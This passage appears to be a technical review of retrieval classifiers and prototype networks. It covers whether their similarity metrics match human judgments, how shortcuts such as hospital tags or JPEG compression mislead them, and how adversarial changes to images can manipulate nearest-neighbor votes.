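None of these studies planted a shortcut in a retrieval classifier and asked people to find it from the neighbors. The existing methods are enough to design such an experiment.

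The experimenters would first have to decide where to plant the signal. If they tag the images that train the embedding network, the metric can come to depend on the tag. If they use a finished network and tag only the stored cases, the vote will depend on the tag only as far as the embeddings already represent it. The small network on the sound embeddings amplified a weak feature during training, but a vote has no training step that could do this. The experiment should include both versions because people build retrieval classifiers in both ways.

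The spurious score needs no change to work for a vote. In the lesion example, a harmless-looking lesion without a tag lies at (0.1, 0). Under the (1, 3) scaling, its nearest cases are D, E and C, and the vote is benign, 2 to 1. Adding the full tag changes the vote to malignant, 3 to 0. Under (3, 1), the vote is benign, 2 to 1, with or without the tag. Repeating this over many queries would show which classifiers are flawed before any participant sees them.

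The experimenters should tag only some images of the marked class because, as with the rulers, even a sound metric returns marked neighbors if the mark is common in the class. If 60% of the stored pre-puberty images have the tag, five neighbors from that class will all be tagged only $0.6^5 \approx 8\%$ of the time under a sound metric. For a tagged query, a metric that matches tags will return five tagged neighbors nearly always. The experimenters should also include tagged queries from other classes, which a flawed classifier will mislabel.

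Some participants would see the neighbors from a sound or a flawed classifier. Others would see influential examples or random stored cases with the predicted label. Comparing the neighbors with the random cases would show whether people learn anything from the neighbors beyond the label. Adebayo and colleagues asked only for a recommendation, which does not show whether a low rating comes from finding the shortcut or from general doubt. It would be better to also ask participants what they think the classifier is matching. Rudin's expectation would hold for retrieval classifiers if uninformed participants named the tag when the classifier was flawed and rarely did so when it was sound.

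## Do images the model calls similar look similar to people?

To find a shortcut in a list of neighbors, a person starts with what the neighbors visibly share with the query. This works only if the metric matches human judgments of similarity. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, stated this requirement for ProtoPNet, which classifies birds by matching image patches to prototypes. The network should rate two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person.

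The requirement can fail in two ways. In a false match, the network gives a high similarity score to two patches that a person finds different. In a missed match, the network gives a low similarity score to two patches that a person finds alike. The lesion example with the stretched hospital tag contains both. The harmless-looking query is only 0.80 from case A, which looks suspicious, so A is a false match. The query is 3.00 from case D, which has the same lesion score, so D is a missed match.

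Hoffmann and colleagues argue that when a person says two things look alike, only people who see the resemblance for the same reasons can understand the claim. If the network's reasons differ from the reader's, the reader would have to interpret its embeddings, which nobody can do. Requiring shared reasons is stricter than requiring the equivalence. In the ruler example, two photographs could look alike to a dermatologist because of the lesions and receive a high similarity score because of the rulers, and the equivalence would still hold.

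### A bird's head matched to a stomach

To produce false matches, Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on photographs of 200 bird species. They took a correctly classified photograph $x$ and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. They then searched for a faint pattern of noise $\delta$ that would move the match elsewhere:

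$$\max_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{k \in T} s_k(x + \delta) - \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{k \in S} s_k(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \frac{8}{255}$$

Here $s_k$ is the similarity between the prototype and region $k$ of the photograph, $S$ contains the regions of the original match, and $T$ contains the regions the experimenters wanted the prototype to match instead. The constraint keeps every color value within about 3% of its original, so the photograph looks unchanged. In a published example, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach after this change, with a higher score than it originally had for the head. The model still labeled all the altered photographs correctly, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

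In a larger test on 200 photographs, the experimenters tried to move each of the five highest-scoring prototypes and counted a success if they could move at least one. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93.0% with another. The rate for a single prototype would be lower. Such noise wouldn't occur by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues say the result is not very surprising, since researchers already knew that small, deliberate changes can fool neural networks. But it shows that a high score doesn't guarantee visible resemblance.

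Training the networks on photographs with similar noise reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

### The same bird in another file format

The second experiment produced missed matches. JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding detail that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed their training photographs, as might happen if they came from different sources. This gave a prototype network a shortcut for telling species apart.

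They then compressed test photographs of the compressed species too. For each one that the network classified correctly, they noted the highest-scoring prototype and looked up its score for the uncompressed original. The two versions look nearly identical, but in the published examples the score was much lower for the original. Scores also fell unevenly across prototypes, so different ones ranked highest. The explanation for the compressed photograph had looked reasonable, pairing part of one bird with a similar part of another, but it didn't mention compression.

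| Underlying network | Accuracy, test images compressed as in training | Accuracy, original test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The 100 species that the experimenters did not compress contribute the same photographs to both columns, so the whole drop in accuracy comes from the 100 compressed species. If all species have about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on the compressed ones fell by roughly 71, 72 and 63 points.

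This problem was much easier to fix. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of all training images, regardless of species, accuracy on the two versions of the test set differed by less than 2 points. On original photographs, accuracy ranged from 1.9 points lower to 0.6 points higher than for networks trained without compression. The prototype scores became steadier, though some unexplained changes remained. But people training a network can apply this fix only if they first suspect the file format.

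Hoffmann and colleagues present their paper as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They tested only ProtoPNet. They suspect that other kinds of noise, such as MRI noise, would have similar effects, but they didn't test this. They worry most about medical images, because people may miss a flawed explanation of a scan, though they easily spot one of a bird.

### The box shows less than the network used

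A reader who compares two patches also assumes that the network compared only those patches. ProtoPNet draws a box around each match on the photograph, but the embedding it compares can depend on pixels far outside that box.

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) explain in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* how the program draws the box. It takes one similarity score for each cell of the 7 × 7 grid, stretches the grid to the size of the photograph, smooths it into a heatmap, and draws the smallest box around the highest 5% of values. This method assumes that each cell describes only the part of the photograph directly beneath it. But a cell's receptive field, meaning all the pixels that can affect its embedding, averages 100% of the image in most of the networks researchers have used for this purpose, and about 70% in the network with the lowest average.

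A pixel can lie in the receptive field and still have almost no effect on the prototype's score, so Carmichael and colleagues tested the heatmaps directly. They started from a random image and restored the pixels of the real photograph one by one, highest-ranked in the heatmap first, until the score recovered. In one network, a cell's receptive field covered only 9.7% of the image on average, but they had to restore 84.1% of the pixels with the usual heatmap, compared with 13.0% with a heatmap computed from the actual receptive fields.

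They also built networks with smaller receptive fields, so that a box could mark everything that affected the score. Accuracy on birds was 75.3% with a receptive field of 9.7%, 79.8% with 52.5%, and 81.8% with 100%. The network with the smallest boxes was 6.5 points less accurate than the best one, whose cells can depend on the whole image.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much the pixels outside the box can matter. They took the prototype with the highest score in each photograph and left everything inside its box alone. They then searched for changes outside the box that would lower the score. If $b$ is the box before the change and $b'$ the box afterwards, and $g$ and $g'$ are the two scores, their first two measures are

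$$\text{location change} = 1 - \frac{|b \cap b'|}{|b \cup b'|}, \qquad \text{activation change} = \frac{g - g'}{g}$$

averaged over all test photographs. Both would be 0 if the box contained everything that mattered. For two boxes of the same size that share half their area, the location change is 1 − 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.67. In one published example, the score fell by 75% although no pixel inside the box had changed. Sacha and colleagues also counted how many prototypes of other classes overtook the original one, and how much accuracy fell.

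Of the four kinds of prototype network they compared, ProtoPNet did worst on every measure except location change, and TesNet was the most robust. TesNet remained about as robust when they retrained it without two of its special training terms. They suspect the reason is its similarity measure, which projects patches onto the prototypes instead of using distance. Their fix is to show the network each training image twice, the second time with everything outside the box masked, and penalize any difference between the two similarity maps. This improved all the networks, but training took about 40% longer. The benchmark searches for the most damaging changes, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary background moves a match.

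A retrieval classifier that compares whole images doesn't draw a box, so it can't mislead readers with one. But readers then have to decide for themselves which part of a neighbor to look at.

### How people rate the matches

None of these experiments collected human judgments, because the images were obviously alike or unlike. Ordinary matches are less clear, so judging them requires asking people. For *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The study covered six kinds of prototype network and ACE, a program that groups image patches into concepts but doesn't classify. The images showed birds, cars, and cats and dogs. Workers needed to know what a bird is, but not how to tell species apart.

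The researchers replaced ProtoPNet's boxes, which they considered misleading, with an outline around the area of strongest match. Each task showed two pairs of images, each made up of a prototype that was important for the prediction and the region of the query that matched it. Workers chose the pair whose marked regions were conceptually closer. They first had to complete seven practice tasks without a mistake. Two of the ten tasks in each batch had answers set in advance, and the researchers excluded anyone who got these wrong. They asked for choices instead of the graded ratings used in HIVE, an earlier study, because people disagree about what each grade means.

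Choosing between two pairs only ranks the networks, since one ranks first even if every match is poor. Davoodi and colleagues therefore ran a second version that added the options "Both" and "None", and collected answers on 1,984 comparisons. They used the same method to ask whether the prototypes, on their own, marked a relevant and recognizable part of the subject.

| Method | Prototype rated good | Match with the query rated similar |
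|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% |

People accepted fewer than half of each network's matches. Nearly all of TesNet's prototypes clearly showed a recognizable part, but people rejected most of its matches, so choosing clearer prototypes doesn't solve the problem. The exact percentages depend on the method. The instructions also told workers to pick the closer pair, so some may have rejected an acceptable match because the other was closer.

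In another task, workers saw a query's ten highest-scoring prototypes with their relative scores and class numbers, and guessed which class the network had chosen. They guessed correctly for 96.0% of ProtoPNet's decisions. The task was made easier by including only queries for which these ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. Still, people could follow ProtoPNet's scoring while rejecting most of its matches, as the critics would expect if prototypes explain a network's vote but not its similarity metric.

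*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method for electrocardiograms (heart traces) and compared two networks. One learned its prototypes from traces labeled with diagnoses. The other, ProtoSSL, first learned prototypes from unlabeled traces by matching different traces of the same patient, then assigned them to diagnoses and replaced each prototype with a real example. Seven final-year medical students rated 20 cases without knowing which network was which.

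| | ProtoSSL | Prototypes learned from labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype is a good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Prototype and patient's trace match convincingly | 82.9% | 67.9% |

The $p$-value was 0.0156 for both differences. This is 2/128, the smallest value the test can give with seven people, so all seven rated ProtoSSL higher on both questions. Yet the network trained on labels was more accurate on this dataset. Its average chance of scoring a trace with a given condition above one without it was 0.900, compared with 0.881 for ProtoSSL. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels favors patterns that separate the diagnoses, which may not be the patterns doctors consider typical.

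The higher ratings don't show that doctors agree with the metric more than Davoodi's workers did. The study included only cases that both networks had classified correctly, so the patient and the prototype had the same diagnosis. A student who recognized that diagnosis in both traces could find the match convincing regardless of what the network had compared. The ratings measure plausibility. With seven students and four diagnoses, they are better evidence of how the two networks compare than of a general plausibility figure.

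### Why a similarity score can't stand in for the raters

Ratings are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a program instead. In *Engram Memory Network*, Kim and Ha (2026) describe a network that classifies images with the help of 2,000 stored training images and shows the three that contributed most. They used LPIPS and DISTS to check whether these three resemble the query. LPIPS passes two images through a trained network and adds up the differences between the network's internal values for each, with weights fitted to people's choices between distorted versions of an image. DISTS similarly compares structure and texture. On bird photographs, the LPIPS distance (lower means more alike) was 0.644 for the new network and 0.679 for ProtoPNet.

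Kim and Ha call these measures imperfect, say they used them "due to feasibility constraints", and list the lack of human ratings as a limitation. There are deeper reasons not to treat the scores as human ratings. LPIPS is itself a similarity metric learned by a network, so a classifier that ranked its stored cases by LPIPS would get the best possible score, whatever people thought of its neighbors. People's choices between two distortions of one image are also weak evidence of whether they would find two different birds alike.

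The scores also don't measure what share of matches people would accept. A reader might easily see a difference of 0.035 or not notice it at all. Finally, images can look broadly alike because of an irrelevant feature. In one of Kim and Ha's examples, the query and all three retrieved images show birds clinging to a tree trunk. They count the matching pose as a strength, but the trunks could also lower the distance. Images from the same hospital scanner would probably score well too, because they share irrelevant features.

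They also ran a subclass test like that of Hanawa and colleagues, which relies on people's categories instead. The training labels named only 20 broad classes, each made up of five finer ones. The top image came from the query's finer class for 39.9% of queries with their network and 19.5% with the best competitor. A program that found the right broad class and then guessed the finer one would score about 20%. The result is better evidence that the network retrieves relevant images, but two images can belong to the same class without looking alike.

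### False matches and missed matches

Judging by these ratings, false matches are common even without deliberate noise, since people rejected 57% of the matches from the best network. The design encourages false matches because ProtoPNet reports the closest region for every prototype, even if no region resembles it, and a retrieval classifier always returns $k$ neighbors, however distant. Nobody has a comparable figure for missed matches on ordinary images. To get one, researchers would have to ask people for similar-looking pairs first and then look up the network's scores.

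Missed matches probably do more harm than false ones because readers don't see them. A false match appears on the screen, so a reader who knows the subject can notice that, for example, one image shows a head and the other a stomach, and trust the explanation less. Readers can't always spot a false match, but they at least have an image to question. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a prototype can look like one handwritten digit while the network treats it as another.

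The retrieved images don't show that a match was missed. In the lesion example, the benign case with the same lesion score as the query never appears on the list, so the dermatologist can't ask why it was left out. In the compression experiment, the reader saw a convincing match and had no reason to think that the same bird image in another file format would get a different match.

Anyone who can run the classifier can look for missed matches by making a copy of the query that looks the same, for example by saving it in another format, and comparing their neighbors. With the ResNet-18 network trained on partly compressed photographs, the copy would have received a different predicted species from the original for at least about 70% of the photographs of compressed species.

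## How agreement between embeddings and human similarity judgments is measured

Davoodi and colleagues asked people about matches that a network had already picked, so they left out all the pairs it had placed far apart. To test a whole metric, researchers first collect people's judgments of how similar various images or words are, then check whether the embeddings rank the pairs in the same order.

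### Ratings and similarity matrices

The simplest way to collect judgments is to show people two images at a time and ask them to rate their similarity on a fixed scale. Peterson and colleagues gathered such ratings for six sets of 120 images, with 7,140 pairs per set. Disagreement over grades led Davoodi and colleagues to ask for choices instead of ratings. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that the rating task also assumes people know how similar two things seem to them, when they may only be able to tell which of two pairs is closer.

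In the multi-arrangement task, people move images around a screen until the distances between them reflect how similar they are. Cichy and colleagues had twenty people arrange 118 photographs this way, which produced a distance for each of the 6,903 pairs.

Researchers put the similarities of all pairs into a matrix, a table with a row and a column for every image, and build a second matrix from the embeddings. They then rank the pairs in each matrix from most to least similar and compute Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is

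$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_p \delta_p^2}{P(P^2 - 1)}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs and $\delta_p$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $p$. A value of 1 means the same order in both matrices, and 0 means no relation between them.

This measure weights every pair equally, which suits a retrieval classifier badly. Four images make six pairs. If the embeddings reverse the order of the two most similar pairs and get the rest right, $\rho = 1 - 12/210 \approx 0.94$. Reversing the two least similar pairs also gives 0.94 but would rarely affect a vote. If each of the 118 photographs had five neighbors, the neighbor pairs would make up at most 590 of the 6,903 pairs, or 9%. A metric could therefore correlate well with human judgment and still often retrieve the wrong neighbors.

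### Finding the odd one out

Much of the recent evidence comes from a task that doesn't use a rating scale. Hebart and colleagues showed people three photographs at a time from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 kinds of object, and asked which object was least like the other two. The answer implies that the remaining two are the most similar pair. The collection now includes 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, which cover less than half a percent of the more than one billion possible triplets.

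To score a network, researchers compute the similarity $S_{ij}$ of each pair in the triplet, usually as a cosine or dot product. The network's odd one out is the object outside the most similar pair. Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.80 for a cat and a dog, 0.30 for the dog and a candelabra, and 0.20 for the cat and the candelabra. The cat and the dog are the most similar pair, so the odd one out is the candelabra. The network's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which its odd one out matches the person's choice.

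The same similarities can be turned into probabilities. For a triplet of $i$, $j$ and $k$, the probability that $k$ is the odd one out is

$$p(k) = \frac{\exp(S_{ij}/T)}{\exp(S_{ij}/T) + \exp(S_{ik}/T) + \exp(S_{jk}/T)}$$

where a lower temperature $T$ makes the answers more decisive. The candelabra gets 46% with $T = 1$ and 99% with $T = 0.1$. The temperature does not change which answer is most likely, so it has no effect on accuracy, but it matters when researchers train a network to match how often people disagree.

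Random guessing is right one time in three. The best possible score is well below 100% because people disagree, especially about triplets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. If 50% of people chose the candelabra as the odd one out, 30% the table and 20% the knife, no program could match a randomly chosen person more than half the time. Hebart and colleagues estimated this ceiling at 67.2% from 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) collected 30 answers per triplet, compared each person's answer with the majority of the other 29, and got 67.8%.

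Other studies define the limit differently. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) reports human consensus, the probability that two randomly chosen people agree. In the knife example, this is $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$, lower than the 0.5 a program could reach by always choosing the candelabra. A score above human consensus therefore doesn't show that a program's judgments are more humanlike than a person's.

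An accuracy is easier to interpret relative to guessing and the ceiling. SigLIP-So400m, a network trained to match images with captions, scores 44.2% on THINGS. Guessing would score 33.3% and the ceiling is 66.7%, so the network's score is $(44.2 - 33.3)/(66.7 - 33.3) \approx 33\%$ of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

### What predicts agreement

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues compared many networks and found almost no correlation (0.099) between accuracy on ImageNet and agreement with people. The number of weights and the design of the network were also almost unrelated to agreement, while the training data and training objective mattered much more. Networks trained on images with captions, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, agreed better with people.

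Among networks trained without labels, SimCLR matched human similarity judgments more closely than Barlow Twins did, although Barlow Twins was more accurate on ImageNet. Unlike Barlow Twins, SimCLR learns to push different images apart. Despite its closer match, SimCLR relied on an irrelevant feature in experiments by Kauffmann and colleagues, where both networks responded to the person holding the fish.

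*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models on four tasks, one of which used THINGS triplets. Fifteen were networks that produce embeddings, and 30 were models that take images and answer in words. Among the embedding networks, CLIP, which learned from captions, agreed best with people. Ten of the 23 commercial models that answer in words agreed better with people than CLIP did, although the uncertainty ranges of individual models overlap. None of the seven openly available models that answer in words did better than always choosing the same position.

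Model rankings changed from task to task. DINOv2 was the best embedding network at judging which of three colors was the odd one out, but only average on the THINGS triplets. At recognizing objects from silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four of them got the same images wrong as people as consistently as people do with each other. A single score for "human-likeness" would be misleading, and a high score on photographs of everyday objects is weak evidence that a model will agree with people about X-rays.

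The commercial models' answers do not come from a neighbor vote, so they show little about the embeddings a retrieval classifier would use. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compared language models' answers to word triplets with the answers their embeddings implied. Larger models' written answers agreed more with people's choices, but the embeddings' agreement with people did not increase with model size. Small models apparently represent similarities that they can't express in their answers.

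### Crowdsourced comparisons of words and images

Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, tested embeddings of words and images together. Each of 115 volunteers made 25 choices, each time picking the more similar of two pairs. A pair could be two words, two images, or a word and an image. For each of 12 models, the researchers checked whether the pair with the higher cosine similarity was the one the person had chosen. Random guessing would match the person's choice half the time.

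The seven text-only models agreed with people on 57% to 69% of the word comparisons. The five multimodal models, which embed both text and images, averaged 52% to 57% across all three kinds of comparison. They did best on images (58.5% to 63.5%), worse on mixed pairs (51.5% to 56.1%) and worst on words, where some fell below 50%. The text-only models did better on the same 100 word comparisons, so the gap is probably real, although the overall averages are not a fair comparison because the text-only models were not tested on images. With only 100 word comparisons, the best score of 69% could be off by about 9 points in either direction.

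The human answers were very inconsistent. On the 161 comparisons that exactly two people judged, the two agreed 52.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Most of these 161 comparisons were probably mixed, because the 917 answers about mixed pairs were spread over 672 comparisons, while word and image comparisons averaged nine or ten answers each.

This inconsistency limits how well any model can do. If a share $s$ of people prefers one option, two people agree with probability $s^2 + (1-s)^2$, which equals 0.528 when $s \approx 0.62$. A model that always chose the majority's option would then match a single person at most about 62% of the time. The multimodal models' 51.5% to 56.1% on mixed pairs is therefore closer to the limit than it looks, though that limit is a rough estimate from only 161 comparisons. People may have disagreed partly because the researchers formed the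 pairs by shuffling a list of words, so the choice was often between two pairs of unrelated things.

### Adjusting embeddings to fit human judgments

Researchers can also use the judgments to change the metric. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues multiplied every embedding by a matrix $W$, chosen to make people's THINGS answers as probable as possible. On held-out objects, networks trained on captions or on a very large labeled collection reached 60% to 61.5% accuracy. The same matrices also improved the correlation with the two sets of multi-arrangement judgments, which the researchers had not used for fitting.

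*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) reports that fitting an unrestricted matrix can increase an embedding's agreement with people while making it less useful for other tasks. The choice of judgments probably contributes to this. THINGS triplets almost always compare three different kinds of object, so they provide almost no information about which of two sparrows is more like a third. A matrix fitted to them can improve the distances between animals and furniture but distort the distances between species that a bird classifier depends on.

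Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, developed a procedure called AligNet to avoid this. They first adjusted SigLIP-So400m to fit the THINGS data. Since most triplets had only one answer, they used a statistical model that learns readable dimensions from the judgments to estimate how people would have divided. The matrix had to reproduce these estimates while keeping a penalty small:

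$$\lambda \left\lVert W - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(W)}{p} I \right\rVert_F^2$$

Here $p$ is the number of entries in the embedding, $\operatorname{tr}(W)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $W$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero if $W$ scales all directions equally, which preserves the order of the neighbors, and it grows as $W$ departs from equal scaling. The adjusted network scored 61.7% on THINGS, about 85% of the way from chance to the ceiling.

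The researchers then used this network as a teacher. They clustered the ImageNet photographs using its embeddings and formed ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. They trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for these triplets, so the human judgments influenced those networks only through the teacher. The training also penalized large changes from the networks' original weights.

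To test the result, the researchers asked 473 people about new triplets of three kinds. The table gives the range of agreement across the networks, in percent. The last column shows how often one person's answer matched the majority of the others.

| Triplet | Before training | After training | One person against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36.1 to 57.4 | 65.7 to 68.6 | 61.9 |
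| Three items from one category | 46.0 to 62.9 | 58.9 to 62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two items from one class, one from another | 70.4 to 93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

Some networks scored higher than a typical person because the researchers compared them with the majority answer. A network that always chose the candelabra in the earlier example would score 100% on this measure, although only half the people chose it.

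The largest gains were for broad categories. An ordinary image classifier had placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colors or backgrounds, and after training it placed them near other animals. The gains within a category were smaller, and DINOv1, the network that had agreed best with people before training, did not improve there at all. A retrieval classifier makes these within-category comparisons when it distinguishes similar species or types of tumor.

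The adjusted networks also did better on ordinary tasks. With one labeled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 tests, and for DINOv2 it rose 2.7-fold on photographs of pets. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. It also rose on four benchmarks in which the test images come from different subgroups than the training images. These results suggest that agreement with people can reduce reliance on incidental features. But the researchers measured accuracy with a linear classifier trained on the embeddings, not a neighbor vote, and didn't deliberately introduce a shortcut to test whether the training removed it.

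### Similar in what respect?

There may be no single correct way to rank things by similarity. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) traces this objection to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argued in 1972 that things can be compared in many ways. A dermatologist may consider two photographs of moles similar because the moles have the same diagnosis, while a technician may consider them similar because they were taken with the same camera. Both are right, so the question of whether the photographs are similar has no definite answer unless it specifies in what respect.

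In 1977, the psychologist Amos Tversky objected to treating similarity as distance at all. He had evidence that people's judgments are asymmetric, so they may find $a$ more similar to $b$ than $b$ is to $a$. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can't reproduce this, because both give the same value in either direction. Neighbor lists can also be asymmetric, but this comes from the positions of the cases rather than from how people compare them. In the lesion example under the (1, 3) scaling, case C's nearest stored case is B, but B's nearest is A, because A is closer to B than C is.

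Tversky also found that judgments depend on context. In 1986 Robert Nosofsky showed that distance can still predict them well if the features get different weights in different contexts:

$$d_w(x, y) = \sqrt{\sum_m w_m (x_m - y_m)^2}$$

The two scalings in the lesion example set weights of this kind. Multiplying the features by (1, 3) gives the lesion score a weight of 1 and the hospital tag a weight of 9, and (3, 1) does the reverse. A person can change the weights when the question changes, but a retrieval classifier normally uses one fixed embedding for every query, so training has already set its weights.

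Born and colleagues built a version in which the weights can change. If $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ are embeddings rescaled to length 1, the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in the context of image $c$ is

$$s_{ij \mid c} = \tilde{x}_i^\top A_c \, \tilde{x}_j$$

A small trained layer computes the matrix $A_c$ from the context image. If $A_c$ left the embeddings unchanged, the measure would be ordinary cosine similarity. In one example, the three images show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With fixed weights, the model paired the cart with the canoe, since both are vehicles, and chose the dog as the odd one out. When the context was a picture of a deer, people paired the cart with the dog because of the horse and chose the canoe as the odd one out, as did the context-sensitive model.

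They tested the method on judgments that Roads and Love had collected by showing people a query image among eight others and asking for the two most similar to it. This task resembles what a reader does with a list of neighbors. For DINOv2 already trained with AligNet, a fixed adjustment raised accuracy from 57.7% to 59.8%, and a context-dependent one raised it to 68.7%. For the original SigLIP, the fixed adjustment raised accuracy from 47.1% to 58.2%, and the context-dependent one raised it to 68.2%.

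Part of this gain may come from how Born and colleagues built the triplets. Each contains the two images that a person picked as most like the query and, as the odd one out, an image that the person did not pick. A model that sees the query could find the odd one out by choosing the image least like the query, without comparing the three images with each other. A model with fixed weights can't do this because it doesn't see the query. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion assumes the two chosen images are also similar to each other, which nobody had asked the participants to judge.

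*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* describes a different solution, which is to name the aspect in which people and models should compare the images. The paper collects a separate set of human judgments for each aspect. In a video example, ordinary similarity between frames depended mostly on the camera angle and the sunshine, but a user could direct the metric to the position of a cup's handle. This would let a dermatologist using a retrieval classifier ask for cases with a similar lesion border, provided that the program follows the instruction and isn't influenced by a ruler in the photo.

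### Agreement on average and the reason for one retrieval

High agreement shows that a metric orders pairs roughly as people do on average, at least for the kinds of images in the test, so its neighbors should usually look right to a reader. There is some evidence that people also find such networks easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found a strong correlation between agreement on THINGS and how plausible people found the models' explanations ($\rho = 0.85$). With only six models, this is suggestive at best, and on the AligNet researchers' triplets the correlation was 0.6 and not statistically significant.

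Agreement does not show that the metric uses the same features as people. Avitan and Golan adjusted 20 networks to fit the THINGS judgments, then used each network in turn to generate artificial answers with as much disagreement as people show. They fitted all 20 networks to these answers and checked whether the network that had generated them predicted them best. Even with millions of triplets, it did so less than 80% of the time, though this was well above the 5% expected from random guessing. Avitan and Golan attribute the errors partly to the adjustment, which changes the distances within each network.

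The lesion example shows the problem. Suppose a dermatologist judges similarity by the lesion score alone. The five stored cases form ten triplets, one of which (A, B and C) has no clear odd one out because B is equally close to A and C. On the other nine, Euclidean distance picks the same odd one out as the dermatologist under both scalings. The metric that stretches the hospital tag therefore agrees perfectly with the dermatologist, even though it labels the harmless-looking query malignant by a vote of 3 to 0. Among the stored cases, the suspicious lesions have the tag and the others hardly have it, so comparing tags gives the same answers as comparing lesions.

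A triplet of the query, A and D does distinguish the two scalings. The query and D have the same lesion score, so the dermatologist would choose A as the odd one out. A is also the odd one out under the (3, 1) scaling, but D is under (1, 3). As with lists of neighbors, only cases where the tag and the lesion disagree can show which one the metric uses, and random sampling produces few such triplets when the two usually agree.

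## Can the neighbors be manipulated?

Random sampling rarely produces cases in which the hospital tag and the lesion disagree, but someone who wants a wrong answer can create such a case. The lesion with a score of 0.9 and the full tag was voted malignant, 3 to 0, under both scalings. If someone erases the tag from the photograph, the lesion's nearest cases under (1, 3) are E, D and C, and the vote is benign, 2 to 1, although the lesion looks the same. Under (3, 1) the vote doesn't change.

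An adversary can manipulate the neighbors by changing the query, adding or altering stored cases, or tampering with the embedding network. Each attack requires different access and leaves different clues for the reader.

### Altering the query

Neighbors first looked like a protection against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network mislabel them. Papernot and McDaniel presented deep k-nearest neighbors partly as a defense against these inputs. They found that an altered image's neighbors in the early layers still tend to come from its true class. The disagreement between layers lowers the prediction's credibility. On handwritten digits, the ordinary network was right 0.7% of the time under each of two standard attacks, while their method was right 16.8% of the time under one and 94.4% under the other.

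However, those attacks targeted the ordinary network and did not take the neighbors into account. Papernot and McDaniel also tried pushing an image's first-layer embedding toward that of an image from another class. This attack succeeded on 19.6% of the digits and 70.0% of photographed house numbers. They argued that the altered images had become ambiguous to people too, or had turned into the other digit, so the label was not clearly a mistake.

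A vote is hard to attack because most tiny changes to the input leave the list of neighbors unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which changes help. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) replaced the all-or-nothing count with a smooth approximation that responds to small changes. When they let each pixel change by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy on digits fell from 98.83% to 17.44%. With a limit of 0.3, it fell to zero. Papernot and McDaniel's own attack left accuracy at 88.91% under the 0.2 limit.

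In a published example, the five nearest neighbors of an unaltered image of a 6 were all sixes at each of four layers. After attacks altered the image, the first layer's neighbors were still mostly sixes, but the last layer's were almost all fives. A retrieval classifier that uses only the last layer would show a 6 beside a row of fives, and anyone could see the mistake. But if the image were an altered photograph of a mole, a reader who can't diagnose moles would see a row of melanomas and take it as support for the wrong answer.

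Low credibility did not reliably identify the altered digits. When Sitawarin and Wagner rejected every prediction with credibility below 0.1, accuracy on ordinary digits dropped to 91.15%, and 28% of the digits altered by up to 0.2 were still accepted. *AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) then reduced accuracy to about 6% with smaller changes overall. A credibility threshold of 0.5 caught 71% of its altered digits but also rejected 48% of the unaltered ones.

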